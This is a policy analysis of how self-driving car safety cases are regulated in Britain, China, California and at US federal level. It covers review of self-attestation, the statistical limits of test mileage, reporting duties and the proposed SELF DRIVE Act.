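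Britain's act makes a company legally responsible for how an authorised car drives itself. Ministers must publish a statement of safety principles for judging whether cars are safe enough. A responsible company that gives the government false safety information, or withholds required information, can commit a criminal offence, with heavier penalties if this leads to death or serious injury. The offence addresses the problem seen after the San Francisco crash, when Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. It is less useful against a company that sincerely believes an overoptimistic safety case. The government also decided to bring forward permits for small driverless taxi and bus pilots to spring 2026, ahead of the full scheme.

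China's standard is the country's first mandatory one for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. It covers passenger and goods vehicles but not automated parking, according to Newsgd's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems*, and replaces a voluntary standard from 2024. TechNode reports that the standard also covers remote assistance, which matters because a remote assistant in Michigan wrongly told a robotaxi in Austin that a bus's signals were off. The benchmark in the table comes from a report by EVmagz, a trade site, on the earlier draft of the standard.

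In March 2026, before the final version of the Chinese standard appeared, IGARR's *China* (2026) described it as including both an assessment of the safety case and conformity tests. Regulators elsewhere tend to treat these two approaches as alternatives. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told the UN working party that the national rule built on the draft GTR but added more detailed provisions. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* describes a draft traffic law that would also require a qualified institution to test whether automated cars obey the rules of the road before their manufacturers could sell them. A separate draft standard would set out the test methods.

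### The risk of an unreviewed self-attestation

Consumer Reports sees value in safety cases but warns that they could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The company that wants to sell the car also writes the claims, selects the scenarios, builds the simulator and decides when the evidence is sufficient. Without outside review before release, the safety case shows only that the company considers its own car safe.

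A safety case can understate risk without containing a false statement. Suppose a company has to choose a reference driver, a set of scenario weights and a method for correcting simulator error. Reasonable experts might accept a range of answers for each choice, and the most favourable answer gives an estimated risk 30% lower than the least favourable. A company that picks the most favourable answer all three times reports a risk about two-thirds lower than one that always picks the least favourable (1 − 0.7³ = 0.66). Each choice looks defensible alone, so a reviewer will notice the pattern only by examining them together.

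The Alliance supports safety cases but opposes mandatory review before release in the United States. It argues that manufacturers there are already fully responsible for complying with safety rules, that long reviews could delay cars that would prevent crashes, and that no country has the expertise to examine safety cases in the depth the draft calls for. It also fears that reviewers could leak trade secrets and that lawyers could use a company's internal safety analysis against it in court.

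The worry about delay is reasonable, because if a new version really does halve injuries, each month of waiting leaves some people injured who would otherwise not have been. A regulator could limit this harm by setting deadlines and reviewing small updates more quickly. The argument that regulators lack expertise is a much weaker reason to do without review. If even a specialist authority cannot tell whether a safety case is sound, the public has even less reason to take the manufacturer's word for it. A company that avoids writing down its doubts for fear of lawsuits will also produce a worse safety case.

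AAMVA (2026), which represents the officials who run vehicle licensing in North America, wants safety cases to have independent third-party review, regular updates based on operating data, and public summaries that protect confidential information. The summaries would let outsiders compare companies' choices, such as whether each company compared its cars with an attentive driver or the average driver.

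The UN rules include several checks on self-attestation, such as audits, assessment by the authority and reporting after release. How well these checks work will depend on how countries apply them. In the January draft of the GTR, confirmatory testing took place only "at the option of the Contracting Party", so a country could adopt the rules without doing any confirmatory testing.

Even a small number of confirmatory tests can expose unreliable evidence. If a tenth of a company's reported results are wrong, an authority that repeats 30 of its tests, chosen at random, has about a 96% chance of finding at least one error. But 30 tests cannot measure rare failures, because a car that fails one test in 100 has a 74% chance of passing all 30. An authority should therefore use confirmatory tests mainly to judge whether it can trust the company's much larger body of evidence.

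### Flexible rules or fixed tests

A fixed test is attractive because everyone faces the same conditions, the result is easy to understand, and a company cannot choose a favourable benchmark. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 59% of US adults strongly supported and another 20% somewhat supported a "vision test" that would check whether automated cars detect and respond to people, vehicles and objects as well as a human driver.

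Driving involves far more situations than any list of tests can cover. Developers can also tune a system to a published test, just as a driving model can learn patterns specific to the generator that supplies its training scenes. Suppose a regulator tests every car with a yellow bus parked on a straight road in daylight. Engineers would make sure their cars stopped for that bus, but passing the test would be little evidence that the cars would stop for a bus seen from a side street.

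Flexible rules can adapt to different vehicles, roads and software. A slow shuttle in a business park needs different evidence from a lorry on a motorway, and a modular system needs different evidence from an end-to-end model. A company can also add a newly discovered hazard to its safety case the same week, whereas regulators may need years to change an international test. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA) supports flexible rules because they specify what a car must achieve without dictating its sensors or software.

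Flexibility causes problems for manufacturers too. The Alliance wants freedom to choose its methods, but also complains that phrases such as "competent and careful" leave companies unsure whether they comply. This complaint is especially important in the US, where federal vehicle safety standards must by law be objective. An authority that applies vague rules may also treat two similar cars differently.

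Regulators can combine compulsory tests with safety cases. Some requirements are clear enough for a compulsory test, such as stopping for a school bus with its red lights flashing and staying stopped until they go out. A car that fails should not be on the road, however good the rest of its safety case is. The safety case can cover situations that no fixed list of tests includes. To make it harder to tune a car to the test, regulators can publish the rule but keep the details of each test secret, changing the approach, the light and the behaviour of other drivers from one car to the next.

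## What California and US federal regulators ask for

California requires a company to describe its safety case to the state before running a commercial self-driving service there. No federal law requires this. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, but those standards do not yet cover how well a car drives itself. NHTSA usually acts only after a problem appears on the road.

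### California's safety case

California approved its current rules on 28 April 2026. A company must test with a safety driver in the car, then without one, before it can apply to offer a commercial service, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Robotaxi companies must also satisfy the state's Public Utilities Commission, whose separate requirements have not changed, according to Inside Global Tech.

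The rules on commercial service are in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*. An applicant has to give "a comprehensive description" of its safety case and describe its evidence in five areas:

- Functional safety concerns faults, such as a brake that fails or a computer that shuts down.
- Safety of the intended function, the subject of ISO 21448, concerns danger when nothing has broken.
- Artificial intelligence safety concerns risks that are specific to machine learning, such as a model that has trained on too few images of people lying in the road.
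- Cybersecurity concerns attacks on the car or its supporting systems, such as a false command over the remote assistance link.
- Operational safety concerns how the company runs its service, including how it maintains cars and trains remote assistants.

The description must also cover the 14 elements of "core safety information" that California DMV's *Order to Adopt* lists for the testing stage. Seven concern the product: its intended use, operational design domain (ODD), system design, integration into the vehicle, testing, communication with people, and cybersecurity. The other seven concern how the company manages and supports it: safety management, maintenance, remote operations, incident response, crash handling, interactions with emergency crews, and misuse prevention. A company can omit an element that does not apply if it explains why.

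Only some of this information is compulsory. The description of remote operations "shall include" the average and maximum delay between the car and the remote assistant. The description of testing "may include" how the company's tests cover known and unknown unsafe scenarios. That wording appears to let a company leave out how it looked for dangers that nobody had listed, which is the part of a safety case most relevant to a coverage gap. Training data and simulator accuracy do not appear in any of the 14 elements. The DMV can still ask for all of this, because the rules let it request any further information it considers necessary.

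The DMV approves an application only if the company's testing satisfies the department that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. California's safety case is therefore more than a self-attestation, because an official can read it and refuse the permit. But the rules do not set a numerical limit for unreasonable risk or require an independent assessor. The DMV's review "may involve consultation with third-party experts", so the department decides whether to consult any. Few motor vehicle departments are likely to employ machine learning specialists, and a review without them could miss a weak argument about training data or simulation.

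### What 50,000 miles can show

California sets a minimum number of test miles on public roads. The minimums for lorries apply to vehicles rated at 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more.

| Stage | Cars | Heavy lorries |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | 50,000 miles | 500,000 miles |
| Testing without a driver | 50,000 miles | 500,000 miles |
| Extending an existing commercial permit | 25,000 miles | 250,000 miles |

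Lorry companies can drive most of these miles in other states if they send California the same reports. Before a lorry can enter commercial service, the company must drive at least 100,000 miles in California at each of the two testing stages. Vehicles that cannot exceed 25 mph need only 10,000 miles.

These distances are far too short to measure the rate of serious crashes. Showing with 95% confidence that a car has a lower death rate than human drivers takes about 250 million miles without a death, or 5,000 times California's minimum for each stage. Even injury crashes are too rare to measure over 50,000 miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so a car that matched it would average only 0.19 in that distance. A car with five times the human rate would still have about a 39% chance of having none. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an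 injury crash only rules out rates above about 60 per million miles, or 16 times the benchmark.

The 50,000-mile minimum is also unlikely to reveal rare situations. A car that meets a particular hazard once per million miles on average has about a 5% chance of meeting it during 50,000 miles of testing. The miles must extend "throughout the intended operational design domain", but the rules set no minimum for driving at night, in rain or near schools.

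The mileage requirement can still check basic competence by catching frequent mistakes. A fault that appears once every 1,000 miles would show up about 50 times in 50,000 miles, and a company whose cars failed repeatedly over that distance would clearly not be ready. The safety case has to provide nearly all the evidence about rare dangers.

### Where simulation counts

When a company applies to change an existing commercial permit, the California DMV lets it support its updated safety case with data from "on-road testing or virtual simulation". The company must still drive at least 25,000 miles on public roads in a car, or 250,000 in a heavy lorry. It must apply again before it adds a new type of road, a new area or a new vehicle model, raises the top speed by more than 15 mph, changes its operating hours, or removes a restriction such as a ban on driving in fog.

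If a robotaxi company wanted to add motorways and its cars passed a lane closed for roadworks once every 5,000 miles, the required 25,000 miles would give it about five examples. It could simulate thousands more, varying the cones, signs and traffic, but then almost all of its evidence about roadworks would depend on the simulator's accuracy. Five real closures could reveal a gross error, such as simulated cones that the sensors detect too easily, but they could not show that the simulator reproduces unusual layouts correctly. California should require, as the UN rules do, a written account of what each simulator can and cannot reproduce.

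The list of changes that need a new application also leaves out an important one, new software. An update like the one that made Waymo's cars pull away while school buses were still stopped would not require an amended application in California unless it also changed something on the list, such as where the cars could drive. Companies could at least send the DMV a short account of which claims in their safety case a major update affects. Requiring approval for every update would be a mistake, because companies release software often and some releases fix dangerous faults.

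### What companies have to report

California collects several kinds of data besides crashes, both in the application for commercial service and afterwards.

| Event | In the application | During commercial service |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Federal crash reports from the past year | Federal crash reports, by the federal deadlines |
| Hard braking | Every event in the past 12 months | No separate reporting rule |
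| System failures | Past 12 months, for Level 3 | Every quarter |
| Immobilised vehicles | Past 12 months, for Levels 4 and 5 | Every quarter, for Levels 4 and 5 |
| Miles driven | Total test miles in the ODD | Every quarter |

An immobilised vehicle is a driverless car that stops in an active lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it away. A system failure is a malfunction that keeps the automated system from driving reliably.

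The mileage reports should let the DMV calculate crash rates for every company it regulates, including those that publish no mileage. Reports of hard braking are also useful because hard braking is much more common than crashes. If a test fleet brakes hard once every 1,000 miles, 50,000 miles would give the DMV about 50 events to examine. Surprisingly, the rules for commercial service have no matching requirement, even though a fleet in service covers far more miles and meets more unusual situations.

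Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice to a self-driving car company when they see one of its cars break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the behaviour as dangerous. There can now be an official record of a robotaxi illegally passing a school bus without hitting anyone, but only if an officer sees it.

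Each car must also store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep it for three years. The requirement does not cover the period after impact, when the Cruise robotaxi dragged the pedestrian.

When something goes wrong, the DMV can now restrict a company's permit without suspending it. It can reduce a fleet's size, hours or area, bar cars from certain roads or weather conditions, or require someone to ride in them. It can suspend a permit immediately if a company misrepresents safety information. Smaller penalties are easier to use early, so they may matter more in practice than the power to shut down a service.

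### How the DMV answered the industry

The California DMV took comments three times between April 2025 and February 2026 and changed the draft after each of the first two rounds. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* gives the reasons.

The department removed wording that would have required a "completed" safety case in "compliance with" standards. It agreed that companies revise a safety case throughout a system's life and that no single standard covers automated driving. Companies must instead explain which standards and methods they used. The department also decided that they could describe how their evidence supports the safety case without submitting all of it, because the full evidence "may be highly technical and voluminous".

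Letting a company summarize its test results is a reasonable way to keep applications readable, but it gives the company more control over what the reviewer sees. A summary might show that a car passed 99.9% of simulated tests but not that all the failures involved pedestrians at night. A reviewer would be much more likely to notice this if they could choose a few claims and inspect the data behind each one.

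The department kept artificial intelligence safety as a separate area, saying that machine learning has risks of its own and that industry frameworks increasingly treat it separately. This was the right decision, because a company could otherwise present excellent evidence about brakes, computers and backup power while hardly discussing what its models had learned.

California also dropped its best-known statistic, the number of disengagements. Companies used to report every time a test car left autonomous mode, even if the driver had taken over as a precaution. Industry commenters wanted to report system failures instead, and the DMV agreed that disengagement reports had not provided meaningful safety insights. The old figures rewarded the wrong behaviour, because a company could improve them by telling safety drivers to wait longer before taking over.

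The replacement has its own weakness because it depends on the word "malfunction". Suppose a safety driver brakes because the car has not recognised a person in a dinosaur costume as a pedestrian. The sensors, computer and software may all have worked as built, so the company could conclude that nothing malfunctioned. The definition includes situations in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited", but that may not cover a model that has never learned to recognise something. The failures most likely to reveal a coverage gap could therefore go unreported.

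The DMV no longer requires lorry makers to submit a list of every route, accepting that this would be a burden as fleets grew. But despite industry objections, it kept its general ban on driverless heavy lorries on local roads with limits of 25 mph or less, citing the complexity of residential neighbourhoods, school zones and city centres. These lorries can use such roads only on a direct route between places such as depots and warehouses.

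### Self-certification and federal crash reports

In the US, manufacturers certify that their cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, without needing government approval before sale. NHTSA can investigate afterwards if it doubts a certification. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and seat belts. For example, the brake standard limits a car's stopping distance but doesn't specify when an automated system should brake. The law firm Covington (2026) reports that NHTSA calls this "an independent question".

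As a result, a robotaxi with a steering wheel and pedals can meet every federal standard without its maker giving NHTSA any evidence that it stops for pedestrians, while one without those controls needs an exemption, however well it drives. Zoox asked in September 2025 for an exemption from parts of eight standards because its vehicles have no manual controls. Tesla put its Cybercab into service in Austin without going through that process, according to Techdirt, and NHTSA opened an investigation.

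NHTSA is now removing requirements that make sense only for human drivers. In 2026 it proposed to exempt vehicles without manual controls from rules on brake pedals, windscreen wipers and gear displays. Garner-Bunch (2026) reports in *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal* that another proposal would allow special lights to identify driverless vehicles. These changes are sensible, but they add no check on how the cars drive.

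NHTSA's main source of information is its Standing General Order, which requires dozens of companies to report crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. The agency eased the order in 2025, but the order still leads to investigations. In May 2026, NHTSA began examining the developer Avride after crashes in Texas. According to Covington, each crash raised doubts about a basic skill, such as changing lanes or responding to a stationary object that partly blocked the road.

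NHTSA's order covers only crashes, so a car can repeatedly pass stopped school buses or block a fire engine without triggering a report. The order also does not require companies to report mileage, so NHTSA cannot calculate a crash rate from these reports alone. Each report describes what happened in the crash but doesn't explain why the company had believed its car could handle the situation.

NHTSA can fill some of these gaps once it starts an investigation. It can demand test results, simulations and internal analyses, as it did from Waymo, and it can press a company to recall a defective system. It can also check whether a recall worked, as it is now doing for Waymo's school bus update. But NHTSA has to learn about a problem before it can use these powers. If NHTSA rescinds the order, California will still require companies to send it the reports specified in the June 2025 version.

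In the last days of the Biden administration, NHTSA proposed asking for more through AV STEP, a voluntary programme for overseeing self-driving cars, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2026. Covington reports that industry comments had indicated that few companies would take part, while safety advocates worried that a voluntary programme would not be comprehensive enough. Both objections were sound, because the companies with the weakest evidence would have had the least reason to join.

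### The SELF DRIVE Act

Representative Latta introduced the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 5 February 2026. The bill would require manufacturers to develop a safety case before selling an automated driving system in the United States. NHTSA would have until 30 September 2027 to turn this requirement into a detailed safety standard.

The safety case would have to support the manufacturer's conclusion that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. It would describe the hardware and software, the ODD, the methods for finding hazards, and the criteria the company used to judge the car safe enough. It would also explain how the car meets a list of competencies, such as recognising the limits of its ODD, obeying traffic laws, and responding to pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses.

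The manufacturer would give the safety case to NHTSA "upon request", but the bill does not require anyone outside the company to read it. The bill also does not provide for approval before sale or for independent review.

| | California's 2026 rules | SELF DRIVE Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the safety case | The DMV, with every application | NHTSA, if it asks |
| Approval before commercial use | Required | Not required |
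| Outside experts | At the DMV's discretion | Not mentioned |
| Minimum test miles | 50,000 per stage for cars | None |
| New software | No new application for an update alone | A safety case for each version |
| Mileage reports | Quarterly | Quarterly, ending after about five years |

The bill is better than California's rules in one respect, because it would require a safety case for each version of the driving system. A company that changed how its cars predict other vehicles' movements might then have to reconsider its claims about school buses. The requirement's usefulness would depend on whether NHTSA counted every update as a new version.

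The bill would also replace the Standing General Order for automated vehicles with a national crash database. Companies would report crashes that met criteria such as a death, an airbag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian. They would also report their mileage, so NHTSA could calculate crash rates. However, the mileage requirement would expire after five years, and the database would still not include illegal manoeuvres that hurt nobody. The deadline for creating the database, 30 September 2026, has already passed, so Congress would have to change it.

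#### What states would lose

The bill would stop states from prohibiting the sale or introduction of a self-driving vehicle whose manufacturer has developed a safety case. States would keep their authority over traffic laws, vehicle registration, insurance, inspections and congestion, and injured people could still sue.

It is unclear whether California could continue to require its permits, and courts might have to decide. A company could argue that refusing to let a robotaxi operate in effect prohibits it. California could reply that its permits govern the use of cars on its roads, not their sale, and that the bill preserves state traffic law. If the company won, California could no longer reject a vehicle for a weak safety case, since the manufacturer would only need to have developed one.

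States would not be allowed to require companies to report crashes covered by the national database unless the state rule was identical to the federal one. California would get access to the federal data but lose its right to demand its own crash reports. It might still be able to require reports on immobilised vehicles, because most of those incidents are not crashes.

#### The arguments and the bill's status

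The bill's stated aims are American leadership, safer roads, better mobility and more jobs. The best argument for it is that a company whose cars cross state lines would otherwise need to satisfy several sets of rules. The federal government also wants consistent rules, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*. Carmakers have separately argued that long reviews could delay vehicles that would prevent crashes.

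Consumer Reports' warning about "unreviewed self-attestations" applies to this bill. NHTSA could request and study every safety case before a launch, but the bill would not require it to. It might read many of them only after a crash. That would help investigators compare the company's claims with what the car did, but it would do less for the people in the crash. Congress could set consistent national standards and still require NHTSA to review each new system within a fixed time.

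The bill was still pending in June 2026, according to Covington, and I found no sign that Congress had passed it by early December. Lawmakers were considering many vehicle safety bills alongside a much larger transport bill. *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer* (Wilson, 2026) reports that negotiations on the larger bill ran into some difficulties over the summer. Lorries are being handled separately. In May, a House committee approved the BUILD America 250 Act, which would create federal safety requirements for self-driving commercial vehicles and let another agency override some state rules. The industry largely supports it.

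### A federal test of driving behaviour

NHTSA is also working on its own rule on how self-driving cars behave. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, described the plan in an interview reported in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The agency will first ask the public and the industry which "behavioral competencies" a self-driving car needs, then develop tests to measure them. It hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The national strategy of September 2026 also promises the first federal safety standards for the competence of automated vehicles.

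Morrison wants objective standards so that a manufacturer can "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. Such standards would address the industry's complaint about vague phrases such as "competent and careful". They would also suit self-certification, because a company could run the tests itself and NHTSA could repeat them. The plan followed incidents in which Waymo's cars drove through construction zones and passed school buses. NHTSA has separately told companies to stop their cars from obstructing emergency crews. All of these situations would be good to test because the correct behaviour is usually clear.

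The federal push for deregulation could slow the rule down. A 2025 executive order requires agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for each new regulatory one. NHTSA may have little trouble meeting that ratio, since it published 14 deregulatory rules on a single day in June 2026. But its proposals on self-driving cars so far have mostly removed requirements.

A practical test also has to be short. If a car must stop correctly for a school bus 20 times in a row, passing shows with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about 14% of the time under those conditions. Such a test would keep clearly incompetent cars off the road but could not rule out rarer failures. The rule would also have to specify when a company must repeat the tests, because a software update could make a certified car fail a test it had previously passed.
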